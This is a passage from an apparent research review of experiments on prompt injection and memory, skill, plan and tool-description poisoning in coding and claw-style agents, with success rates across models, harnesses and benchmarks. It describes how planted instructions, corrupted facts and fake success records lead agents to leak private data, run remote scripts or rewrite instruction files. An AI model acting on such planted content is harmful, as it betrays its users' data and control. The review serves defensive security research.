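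The attack's success also depended on the model and on knowledge of the internal prompt. With the same descriptions but a different model in the simulated agents, the average success rate was 40% for GPT-5, 21% for Grok-4 and 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the original model, the method succeeded only 20% of the time without the internal prompt, but 71% of the time with related prompts that were already public. Keeping a product's current prompt secret therefore gives little protection if similar versions have leaked.

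The user requests came from general chatbot conversations and may not resemble requests to a coding agent. In simulation, Xie, Liu and colleagues scored only the agent's first response, so those results don't show what would have happened later in a long task.

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the real Cline client and checked for actual effects, such as new or altered files. They ran 32 test cases five times each on eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. The attack success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o, and agents completed more than 90% of the users' requests with every model. These percentages are approximate at best, because several of the rates for individual attack types are impossible with the stated number of runs.

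Attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time through a new malicious tool and 95.2% of the time through an altered version of a familiar tool. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents, like people, are less suspicious of what they know. However, the researchers reset the test environment before every case, so the agent had no history with either tool. The experiment shows that a model may follow an altered description, but it doesn't test whether an earlier approval makes this more likely.

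The *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling* paper includes tests of seven MCP clients from November 2025. Each client received a harmless request while connected to a server with a poisoned tool. The table shows the results for the five clients that are coding tools. "Partial" means the attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

| Client | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Creating a disguised link | Running a remote script |
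|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The clients didn't all use the same model, and the researchers attribute many of the safe results to the model's refusal. The link attack failed on Claude Code and Gemini CLI only because a terminal can't display that kind of link. Cline and Cursor ran the remote script only after an explicit instruction to do so, so those two results are a poor measure of what a description can do alone. The table records particular versions, most of which are probably out of date. Ratings based on published reports can also differ from test results. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) rates the risk as medium to high for Continue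 and low to medium for Claude Code, although the two did equally well in these tests.

### From one session to the next

None of these experiments continues into a second session. Some score a single response, and the others end after one task or interaction. Shaikh and Montaruli include categories called memory poisoning and cross-phase persistence, but even these tests use a single user request.

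Single-session results are still more useful for tool descriptions than for an agent's notes, which the agent may rewrite or fail to retrieve. With a saved connection, a later session can start much like the first, with the same description and an empty conversation. The 50% success rate on real products in *QueryIPI* covers many different requests, so it is a reasonable first estimate of how often those descriptions would succeed in a later session if nothing else changed.

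Repeated sessions would not give an attack independent chances to succeed, however. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of cases, which implies that about 85% of the attacks that worked in one run also worked in the other. A description that fails today will therefore probably fail tomorrow, unless the user switches to a weaker model or the server's operator replaces the description. Both can happen over the life of a saved connection. The experiments don't measure how often either happens, or how long users keep a malicious connection before they notice it.

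## Experiments on short-term, plan and long-term memory

Few memory experiments test a coding agent on coding work. Some give a coding agent office tasks, and others test a general-purpose agent on tasks that include programming. (*Bad Memory*, despite its title, tests instruction and knowledge files.) There is far more evidence on long-term memory than on short-term memory or plans. The evidence on short-term memory includes a small test on one coding agent, and the main experiment on plans used web-browsing agents.

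### Hostile content that waits in the conversation

In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared direct and delayed attacks. In a direct attack, an agent reads hostile content while carrying out a request and does the harm during that request. In a delayed attack, the content stays in the conversation, the agent's memory or a skill until a harmless second request triggers it. The agents were general assistants with 330 simulated tools, running on seven models.

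The benchmark has 1,896 test cases and three forms of attack. A planted instruction tells the agent to take a harmful action later. A variant of this attack makes the agent ask the user for a missing detail before it acts. A corrupted fact contains no instruction but supplies a wrong value, such as the wrong product number, for the agent to use when it carries out a user's request. The table shows the average success rate across the seven models.

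| Attack | Direct | Conversation | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Planted instruction that needs a detail from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

An earlier version of the paper gives the rise for planted instructions as 11.1% to 39.9%, but the per-model rates in its table average 8.8% and 39.2%, the figures given in the revised version. The higher figure is for skills. The rate for the conversation, which is the agent's short-term memory, was 27.0%.

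The two versions differ in more than delay. The second request was designed to give the planted content an opportunity to act, while the direct attack had to work during whatever the user first asked for. The direct rate of 0.5% is also low partly by design, because that attack can't finish until the user has supplied something. The comparison therefore shows that a low score on a direct test is poor evidence of safety later, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

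The averages also hide large differences between models. With a planted instruction in the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 17.9% to 74.1%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 3.7% to zero. But corrupted facts in the conversation succeeded 51.3% of the time against GPT-5.4. A model that has learned to reject instructions in outside content may still accept a false product number.

Distance within a conversation gave some protection against corrupted facts. When Li and colleagues placed up to 20 user requests in the sequence, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for corrupted facts in the conversation, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% for those in skills.

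They also ran a smaller test on the coding agent OpenCode, with working tools. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of 150 cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. These totals combine conversation, memory and skills. The tasks involved searching the web and retrieving pages, not writing software, so the results are evidence about a coding agent's harness more than about coding.

### When the agent summarises a long session

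Twenty requests may not fill a context window, but a long coding session often does. The harness then compacts the history, which could remove hostile content or preserve it in a shorter form.

Dash and colleagues tested one version of this with MPBench, their benchmark of 3,240 cases. They ran it on OpenClaw, a personal agent that can also run code, and on Hermes, an agent that writes its own skills. Both used the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the compaction tests, the agent summarised a session containing hostile material, and the researchers then checked the agent's long-term memory.

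The hostile content reached long-term memory in 45.1% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.2% on Hermes. It influenced the agent in a later session in 11.3% of those cases on OpenClaw and 69.9% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and just under 60% on Hermes.

These tests show that hostile content can survive a summary. They measured what the agents saved for later, but not whether the content still influenced the rest of the same session, which may matter more to a developer who keeps one conversation open all day. Claude Code and Codex also use different models and compaction methods from the two agents tested.

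### Plans

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker adds steps to an agent's plan. The researchers used two web agents, Agent-E and Browser-use, mainly with GPT-4o. Only Agent-E keeps an explicit plan. One of its components divides the user's request into steps and checks progress against them, while another operates the browser. For Browser-use, the researchers changed the stored record of the agent's work instead.

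The researchers edited the stored text directly, so their rates cover only the last stage of an attack. They describe their attacker as weak because it can't change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. But write access to an agent's stored state is a lot for an outsider to obtain. The researchers suggest an attacker could get it through insecure storage on the user's device, a compromised browser extension or an exposed cloud database.

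Agent-E followed the added step more often for some subjects than for others. In 75 runs per category, it expressed the attacker's chosen opinion up to 94.7% of the time, promoted the attacker's product up to 78.7% of the time, and gave a false answer to a factual question up to 18.7% of the time. False answers were probably rarer because the web pages it read contradicted the plan.

The researchers also tried to make the agents leak the user's name, address and date of birth during 45 realistic browsing tasks. They first added two defences that told the model to treat web content as data and to avoid unsafe actions. These greatly reduced attacks through web pages, but changing the stored plan or record still worked up to 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use. A warning about outside content may do little when the hostile text appears to be the agent's own work.

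It is unclear how far this applies to coding agents. A test would expose some bad steps in a coding plan, such as a change that breaks a function, but there may be nothing to contradict a bad judgement, such as a poor choice of library. Agent-E's plan lasts only one session, whereas a coding agent may save its plan to a file. A saved plan can do harm for longer, but the developer can also read it.

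### Claude Code and OpenClaw

For long-term memory, *When Malicious Instructions Persist* tests a mainstream coding agent directly. The user asks the agent to answer a quiz question in some material that also contains a hostile rule for the agent to remember. In a new session, the user asks for an office task, such as creating a calendar event. The attack succeeds if the agent also sends private information to the attacker.

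The agents saved the rule in 66.9% of trials on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw. Later sessions leaked information in 81.7% of trials on Claude Code and 55.5% on OpenClaw. The paper defines the leak rate as a share of all later-session trials, so some of those trials may have begun with a clean memory.

With an added safety reminder, Claude Code saved the calendar rule in only 2.2% of trials with images and 6.7% with PDFs, yet the success rate in later trials stayed at 96.7%. An agent can't act on a rule it never saved, so the later trials must have started with the rule already in memory.

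Multiplying the two rates therefore gives a rough estimate of how often an agent would both save the rule and later act on it. Averaged across models, the estimate is about 55% for Claude Code and 42% for OpenClaw. Claude Code saved the rule less often than OpenClaw but acted on it more often. The calculation assumes that the notes in the later trials resembled those the agents had saved themselves.

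The 55% figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk to an ordinary Claude Code user. The agents ran on two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max, not on Anthropic's models, and all the tasks were quiz questions and office work. The write rate on Claude Code also depended on the format, and was much higher for plain text (91.4%) than for PDFs (61.9%) or images (47.5%). The researchers suggest that this is because plain text enters the conversation directly, while the agent needs a tool to read the other formats and is more likely to treat the result as untrusted. Source files that the agent opens with a tool may therefore have a write rate closer to that of PDFs.

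The researchers also gave the agents up to five harmless tasks between the poisoning and the later request. They report no consistent decline, but the attack's success rate was lower after five tasks in all eight combinations of agent and office task. The average fell from about 80% to 67%. On OpenClaw's email task it fell from 36.7% to 10.0%. Hostile notes seem to become somewhat less effective as other material accumulates, though most still worked.

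A planted instruction that fails once may also succeed later. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.5-Plus, instructions planted in memory initially succeeded in 41.0% of the cases where the agent had saved them. The researchers retried the failures once in a new session, and the total rose to 85.6%. If the retries had succeeded at the same 41% rate, the total would have been only about 65%. Perhaps the model was more likely to reject the instructions while the original conversation was still in its context. With skills, the total rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%.

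### Saving, finding and using a false memory

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately for six models. They added hostile text to documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and checked whether the assistant saved a false memory about its user. Of the 700 pairs of documents and attacker's aims, 200 concerned actions such as using a tool or running a program, and the table shows the results for those 200. For the first column, the model decided what to save. For the second, a separate model, the memory manager, chose which saved memories to load.

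| Model | Saved the memory | Retrieved it for a related request | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95.0% | 80.0% |

The paper's introduction describes the range of 60% to 89% in the last column as a retrieval rate, but its results show that it is the rate of use after retrieval. Pulipaka and colleagues began the tests of the later stages with a false memory already in the store because a model like Sonnet 4.6 would otherwise have produced too few poisoned memories to study.

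Sonnet 4.6 was well protected mainly because it rarely saved the hostile memory. Once the memory was in its context, the model acted on it 60% of the time. A user who switches to Sonnet 4.6 after another model has saved a hostile memory would therefore get much less protection than they would expect from its 6.5% figure.

The false memory had much less effect when the user's next request was unrelated to it. The memory manager retrieved it only 13% to 18% of the time, and the models acted on it in 6% to 17% of the cases where it was in context.

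When the researchers combined all the stages, attacks on agent actions succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5.0% of unrelated ones. Multiplying GPT-5.4's three rates gives about 79%, above the highest combined rate for any model, but this is only an estimate because the three rates come from separate tests.

The software around the model also affects whether it saves false memories. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all of them in a set-up like ChatGPT's, but fewer in set-ups like Claude's and Gemini's. The researchers also tried some attacks on the real web products. Both ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main tests, so these results confirm that the attacks work on real products but don't measure how often.

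### How the memory system changes the outcome

MPBench compares two harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw, using the same model. Across all attack classes, Hermes saved the hostile content about twice as often as OpenClaw (66.7% against 34.3%) and was nearly four times as likely to be influenced by that content later (64.7% against 17.4%).

Dash and colleagues attribute the second difference to how the agents load their memories. Hermes copies its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of every session. The version of OpenClaw they tested retrieved notes only when the model searched for them. Claude Code combines the two approaches.

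*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems over much longer periods. The researchers built 155 sequences of tasks covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, but not coding. In each sequence, the agent encountered one piece of hostile text, usually in the first session, and then carried on with ordinary work. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Luna in sequences from a single area, before the researchers tuned the hostile text to each memory system.

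| Memory system | Saved | Later tasks where it was retrieved | Later tasks where the attack worked | Sequences where it worked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The agent had little effect on the figures in the first column, because the test software passed a record of every session to the memory system. The researchers counted even a fragment of the hostile text as saved. Mem0's rate was lower, probably because it uses a model to extract facts from the record and discards the rest. Graphiti kept the text but often didn't return it, because its searches return relationships between facts rather than the original record.

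Yang and colleagues also filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the poisoning. This test used sequences that mixed the four areas. The extra memories competed with the hostile text, and retrieval fell on all five systems. Letta's retrieval rate dropped from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the attack never worked in a later task. An experiment that starts with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to someone who has used an agent for months.

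A low rate per task can still mean a high risk over time. With the extra conversations, the attack on Memora worked in 5.3% of later tasks, but it worked at least once in 45.2% of the sequences.

The hostile text also spread within the memory. In the tests shown in the table, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained hostile text included a version written after the original session. This can happen when an agent acts on a memory containing hostile text and the system then records the agent's actions.

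### Invented records of past success

Some agents save examples of completed work and imitate them when a similar task comes up. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested this on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in the software-engineering framework MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. Its tasks, such as cleaning data, training models and checking results, are much closer to a developer's work than managing calendar events is.

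The attack begins with a document, such as a project's README, that contains code for the agent to run. Running this code builds a store of past examples. Most look ordinary, but some present an unsafe habit, such as skipping checks, as a proven method. The agent later finds these examples because they resemble its current task, so the attack needs no special trigger.

The main finding is that a small number of poisoned records made up a large share of the examples the agent retrieved for harmless tasks. Retrieving a poisoned example doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe action, so this result can't be compared directly with the success rates of the other studies.

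The attack also depends on the agent running the attacker's code. Code with that much access could often do harm immediately, without any memory. Using memory lets the attack persist, because the bad examples remain after the code has finished and can affect other people who share the store.

### Following the same case from start to finish

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed each hostile memory from the first session to its consequences. Its 310 cases cover code and science, daily life, and office work, and the main results combine all three areas. The researchers ran each case once on each of 24 combinations of two harnesses (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models.

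On average, the hostile content remained in memory in 84.2% of cases. Agents recalled it in 76.1%, let it influence their work in 53.7%, and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. They recalled about 90% of the hostile memories that remained after the first session and adopted about 71% of those they recalled. About 94% of the adopted memories led to harm. The best opportunity to stop an attack in these tests was when the agents decided whether to rely on the memory.

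The attacker in these tests could sometimes give the agent an instruction directly, which probably made writing to memory easier. The later tasks also contained cues that made the agent likely to recall the memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models under test, judged most of the stages. In a sample of 500 decisions, it agreed with one human annotator on 90.6% and with another on 91.8%.

### Why the rates differ so much

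The next table compares five studies on the same measures. The middle column counts only cases in which the agent had saved the hostile content, and the last column covers both stages. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the papers' rates.

| Study | What it tested | Saved | Later success, if saved | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Malicious Instructions Persist* | Claude Code, office tasks | 66.9% | 81.7% | about 55% |
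| *When Malicious Instructions Persist* | OpenClaw, office tasks | 73.7% | 55.5% | about 42% |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw, seven kinds of task including running code | 34.3% | 17.4% | about 5% |
| Dash and colleagues | Hermes, the same kinds of task | 66.7% | 64.7% | about 43% |
| Chen and colleagues | 24 combinations, one third of the areas coding and science | 84.2% | 59.6% | 50.3% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models, agent actions, related requests | 6.5–97.0% | about 56–85% | 3.0–66.0% |
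| Li and colleagues | Seven models, planted instructions in memory | 84.1% | about 39% | 32.4% |

Three of these studies tested OpenClaw, with very different results. Its combined attack success rate is about 5% in MPBench and 42% in the office-task study. In MemSecBench, the rate with OpenClaw's own memory system is between 41% and 59%, depending on the model. The studies used different models, hostile content and later requests. For some kinds of task, MPBench also labelled the hostile material as untrusted before the agent read it. An attack success rate for OpenClaw therefore means little without the rest of the set-up.

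Saving a note depends on whether the agent chooses what to keep or the software stores everything. Retrieval depends on whether notes load automatically, how closely the next request matches them and how many other notes could be retrieved instead. Whether the agent acts on the note depends mostly on the model and on whether the note looks useful for the task. An agent can be strong at one stage and weak at the next, as Sonnet 4.6 was.

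For coding agents, the most relevant missing result is a combined rate for ordinary software work on a product's default model and memory settings. Cisco researchers found a flaw in Claude Code's memory that gave attackers a route into a real product, but this doesn't show how often an attack through it would succeed. The rates for office tasks may be too high for coding if developers review more of what the agent does, or too low if the agent has more reasons to reuse old notes in software projects.

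### Removing a bad memory without losing good ones

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could repair poisoned memories. They asked it to clean up a separate copy of each one, always using the same neutral request, which didn't identify the hostile entry. To succeed, the agent had to remove or neutralise that entry and keep every harmless memory that the case required.

The agents dealt with the hostile content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required harmless memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, they dealt with the hostile content but lost at least one harmless memory they should have kept. The removal rate alone is a poor measure of repair, because an agent that emptied its memory would get a perfect score.

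The harness had a large effect on repair. With GPT-5.5, repair succeeded in 86% to 93% of cases on OpenClaw, depending on the memory system, but in only 24% to 62% on Hermes. The memory system A-MEM had both the highest success rate of all 24 combinations (93.3%, on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5) and the lowest (21.2%, on Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

Resisting an attack and recovering from one were also largely separate abilities. On OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing the agent's own memory system with A-MEM reduced successful attacks only from 59.0% to 56.5% but raised successful repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%.

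These repairs started from the memory as it was just after the poisoning, before any later task had used it. In *MemoryDojo*, later tasks often produced new versions of the hostile text, so a user who discovers the problem after several weeks may have more to remove. Chen and colleagues also checked only the memory, but a real clean-up would have to include any code, settings or skills the agent had changed while relying on the bad entry.

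## Experiments that compare surfaces and agents

Most experiments so far used their own attacks, tasks and definitions of success, so a difference between the results of two experiments is weak evidence that one agent or surface is riskier than another. Three studies from 2026 ran the same cases on several agents. Two included Claude Code and Codex, and the third tested only claw-style agents, which are long-running personal agents, such as OpenClaw, that keep their own configuration, memory and skills.

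### RedClaw-Bench

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced RedClaw-Bench, a benchmark of 330 cases, and ran it on seven harnesses and four models, though not in every combination. The attacker can reach the agent only through outside material, such as a web page or a shared document, and can't pose as the user.

The benchmark tests two stages separately. For the write stage, 150 cases start with the agent's lasting state clean and test whether hostile content from outside ends up in it. For the trigger stage, the researchers plant the hostile content in another 150 cases and check whether it leads to a harmful action during an ordinary task. Each stage has 30 cases for each of five surfaces: the instruction file AGENTS.md, a memory file, a user profile, a file called SOUL.md that describes the agent's persona, and skills. The remaining 30 cases are ordinary prompt injections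 that take effect within one session.

The coding agents faced only two of the five surfaces, the instruction file and skills, a limit that is missing from the paper's main results. Their averages therefore cover 60 cases per stage, while the averages for the claw-style agents cover 150 for each model. Codex ran with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

| Agent and surface | Write: attack succeeded | Write: user's task completed | Trigger: attack succeeded | Trigger: user's task completed |
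|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, AGENTS.md | 76.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| Codex, skill | 53.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Codex, both | 65.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | 43.3% | 70.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code, skill | 10.0% | 43.3% | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Code, both | 26.7% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |

With 30 cases per surface, these rates are imprecise. Claude Code's 43.3% is 13 of 30 cases, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 63%. The two stages also used different cases, so their rates can't simply be multiplied.

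The rates are also higher than they would be for a typical attack, because Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had already worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. 20.1% of write-stage candidates and 46.1% of trigger-stage candidates passed. Some rejected candidates were badly constructed, so their failure doesn't mean that an agent resisted them. But if none of the rejected candidates would have worked on Codex, its 65.0% rate at each stage would correspond to about 13% of all write-stage candidates and 30% of all trigger-stage candidates.

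Every case in the final benchmark had succeeded once on OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent used for the selection, but success rates on that agent were 81.3% and 90.7% when the attacks were run again. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences between agents are probably noise.

### Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw

Because each coding agent ran with only one model, the gap between Codex and Claude Code could come from the harness, the model or both. OpenClaw ran with both models, which allows a partial check. On the same two surfaces, the detailed results give these rates:

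| Model and harness | Write: attack succeeded | Trigger: attack succeeded | Trigger: user's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 65.0% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, OpenClaw | 46.7% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Sonnet 4.5 was quite vulnerable on OpenClaw, where it acted on the planted content more often than GPT-5.4 did. The model alone therefore can't explain Claude Code's low rates. Either the harness helped, or Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently in a harness made by its own company.

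Part of the explanation may be that Claude Code did less work. It completed half of the users' tasks at the trigger stage, compared with 85.0% for the same model on OpenClaw. An agent that abandons a task may never reach the harmful step. The researchers report no runs without an attack, so it is unclear whether Claude Code stopped because it noticed something wrong or because it couldn't do the tasks. Most of the tasks were office work on web pages, such as submitting an expense claim. Only a few of the 25 kinds of task, such as setting up a development environment, resemble a coding agent's usual work.

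### Which files agents alter and which they obey

Li and colleagues conclude that SOUL.md is the easiest text file to poison and that agents obey AGENTS.md most. Both conclusions are based on averages over three models in the five claw-style harnesses. The table gives these averages for all five surfaces, calculated from the detailed results where the paper doesn't state them.

| Surface | Write: attack succeeded | Trigger: attack succeeded |
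|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 40.8% | 50.9% |
| Memory file | 40.5% | 45.4% |
| User profile | 41.6% | 36.9% |
| SOUL.md | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Skill | 27.8% | 40.3% |

The first half of the conclusion is weak because the four text files have write-stage rates within about two percentage points of each other, which is too close to rank them. Skills do have a lower rate, which the researchers attribute to the extra steps of fetching and installing a package. The second half has more support, since the trigger-stage rate for AGENTS.md is 14 points higher than the rate for the user profile.

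Neither part of this result extends to the coding agents, which weren't tested on SOUL.md and didn't follow their instruction files more often than their skills. Codex acted on both about equally often. Claude Code acted on planted skills in 9 of 30 cases and on CLAUDE.md in 4 of 30, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Do coding agents overwrite their own instruction files?

Codex's 76.7% write rate for AGENTS.md seems to contradict *Bad Memory*, in which Gadgil and colleagues used hostile outside content to try to make Claude Code and Codex change their own trusted files. They report that such attacks "do not trivially succeed" and suggest that the agents treat these files as more privileged than others.

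The two results are closer than they look. Gadgil and colleagues made their attempts during an initial exploration and did not report how many they made. RedClaw-Bench contains only attacks that had already worked on another agent, about one in five of the original candidates. If someone made ten independent attempts on Codex, each with the 13% chance of success calculated above, all ten would fail about a quarter of the time. A team could therefore try several attacks, see none work and reasonably call the task difficult, even though a set of selected attacks succeeds most of the time.

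The models also differed, and none of the four in *Bad Memory* appears in RedClaw-Bench. The choice of model can matter a lot at this stage. On ZeroClaw, a harness designed for security, the write rate for AGENTS.md was 0% with GPT-5.4 and 60.0% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A difference in the files is a less likely explanation, since both teams were interested in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, though Gadgil and colleagues don't state which files they targeted in their informal attempts. They describe making an agent "overwrite" its files, whereas RedClaw-Bench counts an attack as successful if the hostile text newly appears in the file, so adding a line is enough. Adding a line may be easier to pass off as routine maintenance than overwriting the file.

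The workspace in *Bad Memory* should, if anything, have made writing easier, because its standing instructions told the agent to save anything that might be useful later, without asking the user. However, the paper doesn't confirm that the informal attempts used these instructions. The agents could edit the files, since GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction into AGENTS.md. That instruction was already in a file the agent trusted, so the source of the text may matter more than the file it ends up in.

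RedClaw-Bench's ordinary injections also suggest that agents follow some hostile instructions more often than others. Codex carried out a harmful action within the same session in 23.3% of those cases and Claude Code in 16.7%, both well below the agents' write rates for their instruction files. A model may be less likely to detect danger in saving a rule for later than in doing something harmful immediately, although the cases differ in other ways too.

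RedClaw-Bench is good evidence that outside content can get into a coding agent's instruction file, but *Bad Memory* shows that an arbitrary attempt may well fail. The high write rates in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* don't establish how often attempts on instruction files succeed, because they concern saved memories, which an agent is supposed to write. Testing the models from *Bad Memory* on RedClaw-Bench's rejected candidates as well as its final cases would show how much of the gap between the two papers' results comes from how RedClaw-Bench's cases were selected.

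### The same models in four harnesses

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the harness from those of the model more thoroughly. The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes with the same five models in July 2026. Each combination ran each of 328 cases once, for 6,560 runs in total. The cases added hostile content to 76 office-type tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe.

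| Model | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 81.1% | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.5% | 89.9% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 58.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 46.3% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.2% |

The model made more difference to safety than the harness did. Among runs in which the agent encountered the hostile content or clearly defended against it, the share that were unsafe ranged from 60% to 91% across models and from 73% to 79% across harnesses. *Trojan Horse* found the same pattern with poisoned repositories. The harness can still matter for a particular model, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results differed by 13 points between Claude Code and Codex.

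In *AgentS4D*, Claude Code and OpenClaw scored within four points of each other with every model, so Claude Code's large advantage over OpenClaw in RedClaw-Bench isn't a general property of the harness. The advantage may depend on using Claude Code with an Anthropic model. *AgentS4D* can't test this because it included no Anthropic models and connected the models it did include to each harness through translation software.

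The rates are high partly because, for some aims, an attempt counted as unsafe even if the environment blocked it, and because software answered the harnesses' permission prompts automatically. In 66.2% of all runs, the agent behaved unsafely and still completed the task, so a user might notice little. The researchers could not identify any run of Claude Code or Codex with GPT-5.5 in which the agent both recognized the risk and deliberately took a protective step.

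Zhou and colleagues also compared the places where hostile content entered. Across all harnesses and models, the unsafe share of runs with contact or a clear defence was 91.8% for long-term memory, 86.5% for skills, 64.5% for uploaded files and 62.3% for MCP and other tool services. Each source was paired with different tasks and aims, so these figures can't be read as a ranking of surfaces.

The results are less clear in a small set of cases matched by task, attack style and aim. Memory was 20 points worse than uploaded files, with a 95% interval from 10 points better to 70 points worse. Tool services had the lowest rate overall but the higher rate in all three of their matched comparisons, each based on a single task. Memory and skills had no matched comparisons with each other. The overall order is therefore a poor guide to which surface of a coding agent most needs protection.

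The study contains 25 cases in which the attacker aimed to contaminate reusable state, such as memory or a skill. Agents contaminated that state in 316 of 500 runs (63.2%). This supports the finding that attackers can get agents to write hostile content there, but the researchers deleted the environment after each run, so they didn't test whether the contamination affected a later session.

### What hardening changed in claw-style agents

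*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) compared OpenClaw with two derivatives, NemoClaw and SeClaw, using five models and 406 tasks. It did not test a coding harness, although one of the models is called GPT-5.1-Codex. The overall attack success rate ranged from 20.2% to 69.7%.

Sixty of the tasks concerned persistent state. In 20 of these, the agent read hostile material in one conversation, then the researchers restarted the system and used a harmless second conversation to test whether the material still had an effect. Others involved a malicious skill that changed files directly, or a routine request that led the agent to save passwords in its notes. Across all 60, the success rate ranged from 10.0% for OpenClaw with Opus 4.6 to 80.0% for NemoClaw with GPT-5.1-Codex.

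The clearest result for coding agents is that malicious plugins succeeded in every test on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model. Plugins run as code inside the harness, so the model had no part in running them. They always failed on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills. A coding agent's hooks and start-up commands also run without the model's involvement, and a harness can block them from loading too.

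When the model did have a choice, a stronger model wasn't always safer. In 20 tasks on NemoClaw, the user asked the agent to run a script that came with a skill, and the script secretly collected passwords. The attack worked in 80% of these tasks with Opus 4.6 and 40% with GPT-5.4, even though the overall attack success rate was much lower with Opus 4.6. Niu and colleagues attribute this to Opus 4.6's greater willingness to do what the user explicitly asked.

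SeClaw's added protections helped some models much more than others. Compared with OpenClaw, they reduced the overall attack success rate from 69.7% to 21.9% for GPT-5.4, but only from 21.9% to 20.9% for Opus 4.6. On the persistent-state tasks, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 10.0% on OpenClaw to 31.7% on SeClaw. SeClaw's memory integrity check, combined with rollback, lowered the average success rate of the attacks it was meant to stop by only about one percentage point.

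RedClaw-Bench reports better results for SeClaw, with average attack success rates of 13.0% at the write stage and 10.5% at the trigger stage. In those tests, SeClaw completed only about half of the users' tasks, compared with roughly three quarters for OpenClaw. SaFo Lab released RedClaw-Bench and also develops SeClaw, so the results from Niu and colleagues are a useful outside check. The attacks also differ: some of the tasks used by Niu and colleagues begin with a malicious skill already installed, while RedClaw-Bench's write-stage attacker has to start from outside material.

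## Surveys of published skills, settings and tool servers

The experiments so far show how agents respond to malicious files, but not how common such files are. Several teams have scanned public marketplaces and repositories to find out. Published rates run from 0.16% to 46.8%, largely because the surveys count four different things:

- A risky feature is something that harmless packages often need, such as fetching web pages.
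- A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody else could exploit, such as printing a password where other programs can read it.
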